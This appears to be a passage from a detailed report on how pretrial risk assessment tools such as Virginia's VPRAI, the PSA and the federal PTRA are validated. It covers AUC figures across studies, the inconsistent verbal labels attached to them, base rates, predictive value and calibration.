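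Virginia has begun to test the PSA as a replacement for the VPRAI. Officers in three local agencies have used it since the spring of 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025). The other 32 agencies still used the VPRAI in the year to June 2025, and officers assessed about 36,700 people with it.

In February 2026, a subcommittee of Virginia's House of Delegates voted 10–0 for a bill stating that pretrial officers "conduct risk assessments". Supporters presented the bill as aligning the law with the PSA, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of the hearing, *Committee endorses aligning pretrial law with the Public Safety Assessment* (2026). If the whole state switched to the PSA, it would need new local evidence, because two decades of VPRAI results don't measure how well the PSA ranks Virginia defendants.

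### Using the Virginia tool elsewhere

In the original Virginia data, the same risk level corresponded to different failure rates in different places. VanNostrand compared four types of community and found that, in the highest risk level, 48 percent of people failed in the large urban area, 53 percent in rural areas, 60 percent in the mixed area and 74 percent in the small urban area. She noted that the small urban rate was significantly above the average, but argued that the tool had still classified those people correctly because it had put them in the highest level.

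A judge who took Level 5 to mean a 53 percent chance of failure would have underestimated the risk by 21 percentage points in the small urban area, even though the tool ranked people there at least as well as elsewhere. Its AUC was about 0.75 there and between 0.68 and 0.73 in the other three areas. The small urban sample had only 235 people, so the differences in AUC could easily be due to chance.

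Differences between states can be larger, so several counties that considered the Virginia tool tested it on their own defendants. Community Resources for Justice's *Riverside Pretrial Assistance to California* (2017) describes how Riverside County, California, tested the tool and then considered a revised version. Fresno County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment* covers separate tests of the VPRAI and the PSA. Researchers tested the 2016 revision in Palm Beach County, Florida, and examined whether its estimates were neutral by race, ethnicity and gender.

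The federal courts considered using the Virginia tool but decided against it. Cadigan and colleagues say the administrative office also looked at a tool from the District of Columbia, and concluded that federal defendants were too different from the people either tool was built for. For example, only federal courts handle immigration charges.

### The federal tool from 2009 to 2018

The administrative office built the PTRA in 2009 from records of about 200,000 defendants released between fiscal years 2001 and 2007. Judges had rejected an earlier tool that the office tried to introduce in the 1990s. Cadigan and colleagues partly blame that tool's name, "Recommendation Guidelines", because the federal sentencing guidelines had recently limited judges' discretion.

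The first large test of the PTRA on scores that officers had completed themselves came in 2012 and covered 5,077 defendants. The AUC was 0.69 for a new arrest or missed court date and 0.71 when revocations also counted. The test included only cases that opened in fiscal year 2011 and had closed by the time the researchers extracted the data in June 2012. Officers had completed the PTRA in about 32,500 cases that year, so the test relied on cases that closed quickly, which gave people less time to fail.

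The 2012 study also found changes that the AUC does not show. In Category V, the highest-risk category, the rate of new arrests and missed court dates was half what it had been in the original data, and people in Category V might not have been riskier than those in Category IV. Cadigan and colleagues could not tell whether the category had stopped working or whether officers were preventing failures by supervising those people more closely. Merging the two categories did not improve the AUC.

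The finding on violent charges also reversed. In the data used to build the tool, people charged with violent offences failed less often than most others, so a violent charge added no points. In the new data, they failed more often than people with other charges.

The next test was much larger. In *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)*, published in September 2018, Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks began with 222,296 defendants whom officers had scored between November 2009 and September 2015. They removed 111,400 who had not been released, 24,376 whose cases were still open and 1,151 without an assessment date, which left 85,369.

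Cohen and colleagues wrote that they also changed the source of their arrest data. Earlier PTRA studies had used arrests that pretrial officers entered into the case management system, while theirs used official state and federal criminal records. This conflicts with Cadigan and colleagues, who had written that the original researchers already used criminal records to find new arrests. The 2018 study counted only arrests by state and local police. Released defendants often surrender to federal officials after sentencing, and the records did not distinguish these surrenders from new federal arrests.

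| Outcome | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | – | 0.67 | 0.706 |
| Any new arrest | – | 0.68 | 0.675 |
| Violent new arrest | – | 0.69 | 0.680 |
| New arrest or FTA | 0.69 | 0.68 | – |
| Revocation | – | 0.73 | 0.713 |
| Any of these | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 |
| People | 5,077 | 85,369 | 114,827 |

The AUC for a new arrest or missed court date barely changed after 2012, even though arrests were counted differently and the sample was 17 times as large.

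### The 2024 study

Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp repeated the test on a later group of 114,827 released defendants that included no cases from the 2018 sample. The last column of this table is calculated from the failure rates they report for the tool's five categories.

| Outcome | Base rate | AUC for the full score | Reported interval | AUC for the five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTA or absconding | 1.64% | 0.706 | 0.689–0.723 | 0.70 |
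| Any new arrest | 8.13% | 0.675 | 0.666–0.684 | 0.67 |
| Violent new arrest | 1.54% | 0.680 | 0.661–0.699 | 0.67 |
| Revocation | 10.72% | 0.713 | 0.705–0.720 | 0.70 |
| Any of these | 16.53% | 0.707 | 0.701–0.713 | 0.70 |

A second table in the study gives slightly lower AUCs for revocation (0.705) and the combined outcome (0.701), although these are also labeled as AUCs for the full score. The article does not explain the difference, which is too small to matter in practice.

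The intervals are narrow even for the rare outcomes because the sample is large. It included 1,765 people with a violent arrest, compared with 51 in Colorado's retest of the CPAT. The PTRA almost certainly ranks released federal defendants better than chance for every outcome in the study, although a 1.54 percent base rate limits what one can infer about any individual from a high score.

Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp also found that most neighbouring scores had significantly different rates of the combined outcome. They suggest reporting a defendant's score or using more than five categories. This would recover only about 0.01 of AUC (last column of the table).

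Comparing the failure rates in 2018 and 2024 reveals more change than comparing the AUCs.

| PTRA category | Any new arrest, 2018 | Any new arrest, 2024 | Violent arrest, 2018 | Violent arrest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.6% | 2.95% | 0.3% | 0.49% |
| II | 5.1% | 6.24% | 0.7% | 1.09% |
| III | 8.5% | 10.24% | 1.3% | 1.99% |
| IV | 13.0% | 14.9% | 2.1% | 2.91% |
| V | 16.5% | 17.44% | 2.9% | 3.61% |

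The AUC for any new arrest was nearly the same in both studies, but the arrest rate was higher in every category in the later study. In Category III it rose by a fifth, and the rate of violent arrests rose by about half. An officer who relied on the 2018 rates would have underestimated the risk in every category, although the categories were still in the correct order.

The overall rate of new arrests rose from 6.4 to 8.13 percent. About a third of that increase came from a larger share of released people having high scores, and the rest came from higher arrest rates within the risk categories. Those rates could have risen because people offended more, because police made more arrests, or because the two studies counted arrests differently.

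### Comparing detained and released defendants

The 2024 study was also the first on the PTRA to report the scores of people whom judges detained. Officers had scored 243,454 defendants, and judges released 47 percent of them. The average score was 8.75 for detained people and 6.13 for released people. The two distributions overlapped by about 60 percent, and every score included both detained and released people.

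About 14 percent of released people and 10 percent of detained people scored 7, while 12 percent of released people and 16 percent of detained people scored 8. These percentages imply that judges detained about 44 percent of people who scored 7 and 60 percent of those who scored 8, although both scores are in Category III.

Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp suggest that the overlap might ease concerns, "to some degree", about using the failure rates of released people to estimate what detained people would have done. It gives researchers some released people to learn from at each score. But because of the selective-labels problem, it doesn't show that a detained person with a score of 8 would have behaved like a released person with the same score. The authors acknowledge that the groups probably differ in unmeasured ways.

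If both sets of scores follow bell curves of similar width, the averages imply that a randomly chosen detained person would have a higher score than a randomly chosen released person about 77 percent of the time. The PTRA would therefore separate detained people from released people better than it separates released people who fail from those who don't. One reason is that judges consider many of the same facts, such as criminal history. Because the people they release have a narrower range of scores, the tool's AUC among all defendants could be higher than the published figures, but nobody can confirm that from these data.

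### The proposal for three scores

Some federal officers objected that the PTRA does not address how dangerous a defendant is and omits factors that the law requires judges to consider. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp responded by designing three separate scales.

| Scale | Items | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 13 | 0.68 |
| Arrest for a violent, weapons, sex or drug trafficking offence | 19 | 0.74 |
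| Arrest for any other offence | 14 | 0.71 |

The article describes these AUCs as slightly higher than the current tool's. This is wrong for failure to appear, where the current PTRA has an AUC of 0.706 and the new scale has 0.68. The two new arrest scales have higher AUCs than the current tool has for arrests, but they predict different outcomes. The PTRA's 0.680 is for violent arrests, while the new 0.74 also covers weapons, sex and drug trafficking arrests. A fair comparison would test the old score on the new outcomes, but the article doesn't report one. It also doesn't describe testing the new scales on a separate group of people, so some of the improvement could disappear in use.

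The three scales would need 32 different items instead of 11, making more work for officers, so Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp also tried a shorter version. It keeps eight of the current items and adds several on criminal history and the current charge, such as earlier convictions for violent felonies. They say it was as accurate as the longer version but give no AUCs for it.

In 2018, Cohen and colleagues called it "remarkable" that one score could predict such different outcomes, and thought a single score might still be a good choice because it was simple. We can't tell from the AUCs whether a single score is a good choice now. In September 2024, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp presented their revisions only as possible directions and said the decision would depend partly on the views of people in the field.

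### Who tests the tools

Marie VanNostrand led the research for Virginia's 2003 tool, co-wrote the 2009 retest and helped produce the 2016 revision. By 2009 she worked for the firm Luminosity. Kenneth Rose, her co-author on the retest, had been an analyst at the state department and served on the committee that advised on the original tool. The agencies that used the tool also looked up the outcomes of their own cases.

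Christopher Lowenkamp has a similar role in the federal system. He helped develop the PTRA and co-wrote the 2012, 2018 and 2024 studies, and his co-authors on all three worked for the administrative office. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp say one aim of the 2024 study was "to support further officer reliance on the PTRA". The people choosing the outcomes and exclusions had a reason to want a good result. This does not make the results wrong, and an outside team would struggle to assemble so many records.

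The most detailed outside criticism is Frank's (2021) *Shedding Light on the United States Pretrial Services Agency’s Pretrial Risk Assessment*, published in the American Bar Association's magazine *Criminal Justice*. Frank argued that nobody independent of the tool's developers and supporters had tested it properly, and that outsiders could not examine the original data.

Frank's most important point is that pretrial officers have some control over the outcomes. They decide whether to report a failed drug test, and they can arrange for a defendant who has missed an appointment to surrender quietly. Such underreporting could raise or lower the AUC, depending on whose violations went unreported, although Frank thought it would make the tool look better. If officers overlooked violations mainly among people with low scores, the AUC would be too high.

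The 2018 study largely removed this problem for arrests by using official records, but its data on missed court dates and revocations still came from the officers' own system. Revocation had the highest AUC of any single outcome in both 2018 and 2024, and 65 percent of the people who failed in any way in the 2024 study had been revoked. Officers often know a defendant's score when they decide how closely to supervise them, and closer supervision uncovers more violations. The AUC of 0.713 for revocation is therefore weaker evidence about defendants' behaviour than the AUC of 0.675 for arrests.

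Frank also objected that combining missed court dates, arrests and violations could exaggerate the tool's ability to predict any one of them. This was a fair criticism of the 2012 study, but the 2018 study had already tested each outcome separately, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.73.

Some of his other claims are mistaken. He gave 85,369 as the number of people used to build the PTRA, but that was the size of the 2018 test sample. He also thought the developers had divided people into five equal groups, but Cohen and colleagues report that the developers chose the categories by inspecting the failure rates. In the 2018 sample, 33 percent of people were in Category I and 3 percent were in Category V. The magazine later corrected his statement that VanNostrand and a colleague had developed the tool.

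Frank had better support for his argument that the people in federal court had changed since 2001. Arrests for non-violent federal sex offences, for example, rose from 831 that year to 3,114 in 2015. Many of these defendants own a home and have a degree, a steady job and no criminal record, so they tend to get low scores. Frank believed they were still a serious risk, but he gave no failure rates for them.

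Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp do not cite Frank, although their later data cover the years of change that concerned him. They show that the AUCs held up across federal defendants as a whole, but they don't give results by type of charge, which would show whether the tool underestimates the risk of people charged with sex offences. The proposed scale for dangerous arrests would count any current or past child victim.

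## Deciding whether an AUC is high enough

The federal PTRA's AUCs have stayed between 0.67 and 0.73 in three tests, so its ranking ability is fairly stable. A court still has to decide whether that ability is good enough for the tool to be used. Official reports usually describe the AUC as "fair" or "good", but those labels come from a scale for research on human behaviour in general, which isn't based on how courts use scores.

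### Where "fair", "good" and "excellent" come from

The usual labels for AUC values appear in Desmarais and Singh's (2013) review of prison and probation tools, *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings in the United States*.

| Label | AUC | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | below 0.55 | below 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.55–0.63 | 0.20–0.49 |
| Good | 0.64–0.71 | 0.50–0.79 |
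| Excellent | 0.71 or more | 0.80 or more |

Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Desmarais and Singh renamed these levels fair, good and excellent, and based the matching AUCs on calculations published in 2005 by Rice and Harris, who had urged researchers to report numbers instead of verbal labels.

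If the scores of people who fail and people who don't both follow bell curves with the same spread, the conversion is:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula includes √2 because the AUC compares two randomly chosen people, and the difference between two people's scores varies more than one person's score does. For a d of 0.5, d / √2 is 0.354, and 63.8 percent of the curve lies below that point, so the AUC is 0.638, the lower limit of "good". A d of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.556, and a d of 0.8 gives 0.714.

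An "excellent" tool can still give similar scores to many people who fail and many who don't. With a d of 0.8, the two groups' bell curves overlap by 69 percent. A cut-off halfway between their average scores would flag 66 percent of the people who fail and 34 percent of those who don't.

The label can also change with the statistic. Desmarais and Singh found that most tools were poor when judged by odds ratios, but the same tools' AUCs ranged from fair to excellent. One reason could be that many odds ratios measure the effect of a single extra point. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that in New Mexico, each extra point on the PSA's six-point missed-court scale lowers the odds of appearing by about 25 percent, after adjusting for supervision and other factors. This means the odds of missing court rise by a factor of about 1.33 per point, which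 is "poor" on Desmarais and Singh's scale. The unadjusted odds of missing court are 9.6 times as high at the highest score as at the lowest, which is "excellent" on the same scale.

Severson and colleagues also call the violence flag's odds ratio the strongest of the three, although the flag has the lowest AUC. The flag has only two values, so its odds ratio covers its full range in one step.

### The same AUC under different labels

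Labels often change as one report cites another. Severson and colleagues attribute their labels to Desmarais and Singh, but call AUCs of 0.56 to 0.63 poor, 0.64 to 0.70 fair and anything above 0.71 good to excellent. These labels are about one grade harsher than the originals. Medical researchers use different scales. The table applies four scales to the AUCs that Severson and colleagues report for the PSA.

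| Scale | Violence flag (0.584) | New arrest (0.678) | Missed court (0.713) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2013 scale | Fair | Good | Excellent |
| The 2013 scale as cited in New Mexico | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Guide to diagnostic biomarkers | No value | Poor | Acceptable |
| Study of breastfeeding problems | No label | Acceptable | Good |

The biomarker scale comes from *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, which says there is no absolute consensus on an acceptable AUC. The last row is from *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates*.

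Some summaries leave out the numbers. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023) lists the PTRA as "good-to-excellent" and the PSA as "fair-to-good" without giving an AUC for either, so readers can't tell how far apart the two tools are or whether the underlying studies used the same scale. *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies* (Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn, 2013) reviewed 47 studies of violence tools and found that researchers disagreed about what counted as a small, moderate or large AUC and often misinterpreted their results.

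Fixed thresholds may also affect the AUCs that researchers report. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, warn that medical researchers may re-analyse their data until the AUC reaches a level that counts as good. A validation team whose tool has an AUC of 0.70 could be tempted to do the same.

### Why medicine sets a higher bar

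Part of the difference comes from the task. A diagnostic test detects a disease the patient already has, while a pretrial tool predicts an event that hasn't happened yet and may depend on a lost job, a bus that doesn't come or a police patrol. Even a tool that calculated each defendant's exact risk could not have an AUC of 1.0, because some low-risk people fail and many high-risk people don't.

The highest possible AUC depends on how much people's true risks differ. If those risks were spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent, a tool that estimated each person's risk exactly would have an AUC of about 0.71. If the imaginary county's defendants had only three levels of true risk (12, 22 and 37 percent), its tool's AUC of 0.653 would be the highest possible.

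It is therefore unfair to call the developers of a pretrial tool less skilled than those of a cancer test because their tool has a lower AUC. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) similarly say in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* that comparisons with medicine are difficult because the predictors and outcomes differ. They don't use verbal thresholds, partly because the right threshold depends on how a court will use the tool.

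A weak ranking is no more useful to a judge when the outcome is hard to predict. An AUC of 0.65 describes the same ability to rank pairs of people in a courtroom as in a hospital. If nobody can rank defendants any better, a court may have good reason to rely less on ranking them. Nobody knows the highest AUC a tool could achieve, so a developer can't assume that a tool has reached it.

### What "better than 0.50" establishes

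Many validation studies test whether the AUC is above 0.50 by more than chance would explain. Passing this test shows only that the scores contain some information. In a sample of 100,000 defendants, a fifth of whom fail, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.002, so a tool with an AUC of 0.51 would pass easily even though it would be almost useless.

Singh (2013) points out in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* that an AUC above 0.50 also doesn't show that a tool beats the base rate, meaning that it does better than someone who knows only how common the outcome is. His example is the Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sex offences, on which scores of 6 or more mean high risk. Suppose 100 men leave prison and only one reoffends. He had scored 5, and the others had scored between 0 and 4. The AUC is a perfect 1.0, even though the tool labelled no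 one high risk.

A court that adopts a tool is replacing or supplementing another way of deciding, so the natural comparison is with that other method. If a rule that uses only age and past record has an AUC of 0.65 and a longer tool has 0.67, the longer tool is 0.17 above chance but only 0.02 above the simpler rule.

### Rules that use only age and record

In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran the best-known test of a very short rule, using records on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their model predicted new arrests within two years from only age and number of past convictions. It was right 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for the commercial tool COMPAS. The share of correct predictions depends on the cut-off, but the result gives little sign that COMPAS's extra information helped.

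In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020), Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested short scoring rules in 22 fields and examined bail decisions in detail. Their bail rule used age and past missed court dates, with weights simple enough to add up mentally. It performed about as well as complex models that used far more information.

Short tools can rank people as well as long ones. In Colorado, four items ranked people as well as all 11 items in the pilot version of the CPAT-R. The tools that Desmarais and Singh reviewed had between four and 130 items, and none was consistently more accurate than the rest. Many items overlap, since a person with several convictions is also likely to have been in prison and to have missed court. Once a tool counts one or two of these facts, the others add little to the ranking.

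A short rule with the same AUC as a longer tool isn't necessarily the better choice. It may give more weight to youth, for example, and a court may have reasons to object to that. But a developer who wants officers to spend half an hour on an interview should be able to show what the interview adds.

### Predictions by ordinary people

Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, with age, sex, current charge and past record. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 defendants. The majority prediction was right for 67.0 percent of defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65.2 percent of the same group. The AUCs were 0.71 for the pooled human predictions and 0.70 for COMPAS. Individual participants did slightly worse than COMPAS.

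*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) names Dressel and Farid's study among the sources critics cite most prominently when they call for an end to risk tools. It also lists several published rebuttals. In one, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got similar results under the same conditions. However, Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which rarely happens in court. Without that feedback, people did worse than statistical models. They also did worse than the models when both had more facts.

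These experiments compare predictions by people and formulas given much the same written facts. They test how well people combine those facts into a prediction, but not what a judge can learn from a hearing.

In the wider literature, structured tools are typically more accurate than unaided human judgement. Fazel and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research for this finding. Desmarais and Singh overstate the case when they write that unstructured predictions are "less accurate than chance", since clinicians did substantially better than chance in Mossman's 58 data sets.

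### Comparing a tool with judges

Nobody can measure a judge's AUC from ordinary court records. A decision to release or detain is a score with only two values, and outcomes are known only for the defendants the judge released, who all have the same score. Every pair of these defendants is tied, so the AUC is 0.5 however good the judge is.

Differences between judges allow a better test. Suppose a court assigns 100 similar defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 fail, and the stricter judge releases 80, of whom 20 fail. The stricter judge's ten extra detentions therefore prevented about seven failures.

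A researcher can now take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the ten with the highest scores on the tool. If nine of those ten had failed, the tool would have done better than the stricter judge despite using less information. If only four had failed, the judge would have done better, perhaps because of something that came up at the hearing. A real study would need thousands of cases, but the researcher would not have to guess what any detained person would have done.

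Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They estimated that releasing people according to a machine-learning model's predictions could cut pretrial failures by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures. Unlike the comparison between judges, these estimates require assumptions about how detained people would have behaved if released.

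If a tool beats judges who have more information, the judges are probably misusing some of what they know. A sympathetic manner or an angry outburst in court may affect a judge more than it should. But judges may also have other aims. A judge who detains a low-scoring man because he has threatened a witness hasn't made a mistake just because the man would have come to court. So a study that counts only missed court dates can make judges look worse than they are.

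Even if a tool beats judges in a simulation, giving them its score may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

### What systematic reviews find

Desmarais and colleagues found 11 studies of six pretrial tools, completed by December 2018. They describe the results as typically "good to excellent" and conclude that the tools' accuracy is acceptable. On the 2013 scale, "good" begins at an AUC of 0.64. Their search ended before Colorado's 2020 study, whose AUCs were mostly lower.

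Fazel and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about tools for people already convicted. They reviewed 36 studies covering 597,665 people and focused on the 16 that had more than 500 people and no author who had helped develop the tool. The AUCs in those 16 studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. They describe the evidence for the tools as poor to moderate, though the same AUCs would be fair to excellent on the 2013 scale.

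| Tool | Independent studies of over 500 people | Pooled AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R, a 54-item interview tool | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.68 |
| PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist | 2 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.70 |
| PCRA, the federal probation tool | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Static-99, for sex offences | 4 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.73 |

AUCs were typically higher in small studies and in studies by a tool's own developers. Developers have done much of this research. In the earlier review by Desmarais and Singh, 31 percent of the samples came from studies by the tool's author.

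Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 studies as having a high risk of bias. In ten, the researchers could look for new offences only in one state or region, so anyone who moved away and reoffended could be recorded as not having reoffended. Fazel and colleagues concede that their checklist was designed for medicine and may be too strict for research on crime.

Fazel and colleagues define independence narrowly, excluding only a tool's developers. One of the two PCRA studies is by Thomas Cohen, who worked for the federal courts' administrative office. They also present OxRec, another reoffending tool, as better, with an AUC of 0.76, but the study they cite for it is by Fazel himself.

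### The PSA's results from place to place

The PSA uses the same nine items and weights everywhere, so its results show how much an AUC can vary without any change to the tool. The first three rows of this table come from APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*, a 2021 summary that gives some results only as minimums. The other two come from Severson and colleagues.

| Place and year of study | Cases | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
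|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2018 | over 168,000 | above 0.64 | above 0.64 | above 0.64 |
| Lucas County, Ohio, 2020 | nearly 50,000 | above 0.60 | above 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| Harris County, Texas, 2020 | over 60,000 | 0.55 | above 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico, 2021 | 10,289 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Two New Mexico districts, 2025 | 10,872 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 |

APPR calls the Harris County AUC of 0.55 "fair", but the corresponding Cohen's d of 0.18 is "poor" in Desmarais and Singh's table. The ratings differ because the AUC threshold is rounded down from 0.556. The figures for Kentucky also differ between sources. Severson and colleagues give AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70, but APPR's summary lists 0.68 as the highest in any of the studies it covers.

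The New Mexico study of December 2025 has "statewide" in its title, but its AUCs come from two of the six judicial districts it was meant to cover. Severson and colleagues received 53,268 cases and kept about a fifth, mainly because jail records in the other districts were unreliable. Some jails kept handwritten release logs, and in several counties more than half the logs were missing.

The overall AUC for missed court dates, 0.713, is higher than the AUC in either district (0.704 in the First and 0.700 in the Thirteenth). This can happen when researchers pool places with different failure rates. People in the First District missed court more often (35 percent, compared with 21 percent) and had a higher average score. The score therefore correctly ranks someone who missed court there above someone who appeared in the Thirteenth more often than it correctly ranks two people from the same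 district, but this doesn't help a judge who works in only one district.

The 0.713 may also be slightly too high as a pooled figure. The appearance rates that Severson and colleagues give for each score imply an AUC of 0.706, and the same calculation reproduces their other two AUCs to within 0.002. That small difference moves the PSA from "excellent" to "good" on the 2013 scale. Sampling error alone could also change the rating, since the 95 percent interval around 0.706 runs from about 0.69 to 0.72.

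More seriously, the study's sample description lists only 83.4 percent of people as released before trial, although Severson and colleagues say they excluded anyone who stayed in custody throughout. If the other 1,800 or so people were in jail and counted as successes, all three AUCs could be wrong. They would be too low if most of those people had high scores.

The violence flag is weak. The study's figures imply that it flagged about 28 percent of the people who had a new violent charge or arrest. Severson and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly partly because it gives only a yes or no.

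The PSA's AUCs for missed court dates range from 0.55 to 0.71, so no single AUC describes how well it predicts them. The CSG Justice Center, which publishes guidelines for tools used after conviction, treats predictive validity as a property of the assessment results, not of the tool itself. It recommends that agencies test a tool locally, ideally before using it.

### Whether machine learning does much better

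More complex models can use combinations of factors that a points scale misses, such as age and past missed court dates, if a missed date matters more for younger people. The bail rule in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* suggests that these combinations add little when the model uses ordinary court records, but that study is from 2020 and methods have improved since.

Severson and colleagues fitted random forests and XGBoost, two machine-learning methods based on decision trees, to the New Mexico data. They used the models only to rank the PSA's items by importance and did not report their AUCs. For court appearance, missed dates more than two years old ranked as the most important item, while those in the last two years were among the least important. The PSA gives recent missed dates more weight, so different weights might improve its ranking of defendants in New Mexico. But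 importance scores are unreliable when items overlap, and comparing AUCs on new defendants would have been a more direct test.

Steging and Zbiegień's three kinds of model did almost equally well on released people in Pennsylvania. They didn't compare the models with a points tool, so we can't tell from their study whether any of them would have beaten one.

A better algorithm also can't recover information that the records don't contain. Text messages about court dates, travel distance or current housing might improve predictions more than a new way of combining past convictions. Collecting this information would create more work for officers and intrude more on defendants, and a court would have to weigh that against any gain in AUC.

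## From a ranking to a decision about one defendant

A higher AUC means a better ranking of defendants, but a judge at a release hearing has to decide whether one person's chance of failure is high enough to justify jail or a condition of release. That decision requires a probability, a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and evidence that jail or the condition would help, none of which the AUC provides. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, even the Justice Department, which relies on the AUC to defend PATTERN, concedes that the AUC gives no information about the accuracy of the high-risk label.

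### The same ranking at a lower base rate

In the imaginary county, 74 of the 200 people in the High category fail, so the positive predictive value of a High score is 37 percent. This depends on the county's base rate as well as on the tool. The relationship is simplest in odds, meaning the number of failures for each non-failure:

odds among people flagged = odds among everyone × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

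The odds of failure for the whole county are 200 to 800, or 0.25. People who fail are scored High at a rate of 0.37, which is 2.35 times the 0.1575 rate for people who don't. A High score therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.587, or 37 failures for every 63 non-failures. The 2.35 comes from the ROC curve, while the 0.25 comes from the county's failure rate.

Now suppose the county uses the tool to predict something rarer and the ROC curve stays the same.

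| Base rate | AUC | Predictive value of High | Correct if the county flags High | Correct if it flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.653 | 37% | 74.8% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.653 | 21% | 79.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.653 | 11% | 81.9% | 95% |
| 2% | 0.653 | 4.6% | 83.3% | 98% |

At a 2 percent base rate, about 21 people in the High category don't fail for each one who does. To raise the predictive value to 50 percent, the county's tool would have to flag people who fail at 49 times the rate it flags people who don't, instead of 2.35 times. If it still caught 37 percent of the failures, it could flag only about one in 130 of the people who don't fail, compared with about one in six now.

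Federal data on violent arrests resemble the bottom row. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp found that 3.61 percent of people in the PTRA's highest category had a violent arrest. Being in that category multiplies the odds of a violent arrest by 2.4, about as much as a High score does in the county. About 89 percent of the people with a violent arrest were in lower categories.

These rates are observed, but estimating how good a federal tool would have to be to do much better requires a model. If the scores of people with and without a violent arrest followed bell curves of equal spread, a tool would need an AUC of about 0.94, compared with the PTRA's 0.680, to catch 37 percent of the violent arrests with a predictive value of 50 percent.

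### Why accuracy is also a poor guide

In the table, the share of correct predictions rises from 74.8 to 83.3 percent as the base rate falls, even though a High score becomes a much weaker sign that someone will fail. Most of the correct predictions are about people who were never likely to fail.

Flagging another category increases the number of correct predictions only if more than half of the people in it fail. No category in the county has a failure rate near half, so the county makes the fewest mistakes by flagging nobody. The same is true of the PTRA, because even in its highest category only 36.55 percent of people missed court, had a new arrest or had their release revoked.

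A tool can also have a low error rate and still miss many of the people who are later arrested. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that 15 percent of the people in PATTERN's test sample had a violent arrest within three years. A tool that failed to flag half of them but made no other errors would have an error rate of 7.5 percent.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note that in sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, an equivalence most legal and ethical systems reject. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

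The ten-person example from Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues shows what equal counting leaves out. It lists the people from lowest to highest score, with F for someone who fails and N for someone who doesn't.

| | Order of scores | AUC | Correct with the cut-off in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | N N N F F N N F F F | 0.84 | 6 of 10 |
| Second ranking | F N N N N F F F F N | 0.64 | 8 of 10 |

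Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues observe that moving the first ranking's cut-off one place to the left makes seven predictions correct, still fewer than the second ranking. But moving it two places makes eight correct, so the rankings are tied. (In their other pair of rankings, the lower AUC wins even at the best cut-offs, with 90 percent correct against 80.)

The tied rankings lead to different mistakes. The first flags all five people who fail and two who don't, while the second flags four of the five and one person who doesn't fail. A court that uses the flag to send text reminders would prefer the first, since an unnecessary text does little harm, but a court that uses it to detain people might prefer the second.

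### When the stated risks are wrong

A judge who acts on a probability needs it to be roughly correct. Suppose the county's tool gives risks of 6, 11 and 18.5 percent for its three categories, when the true rates are 12, 22 and 37 percent. The AUC is still 0.653. But if the court supervises everyone with a stated risk of at least 20 percent, it supervises nobody. With the correct risks, it would supervise 500 people, 140 of whom go on to fail.

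The Brier score can detect this problem. It is the average squared gap between each person's stated risk and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and no failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

| What the county tells judges | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 22 or 37 percent, by category | 0.653 | 0.151 |
| 6, 11 or 18.5 percent, by category | 0.653 | 0.163 |
| 20 percent for everyone | 0.5 | 0.160 |

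By this measure, the halved risks are worse than giving every defendant the county's average.

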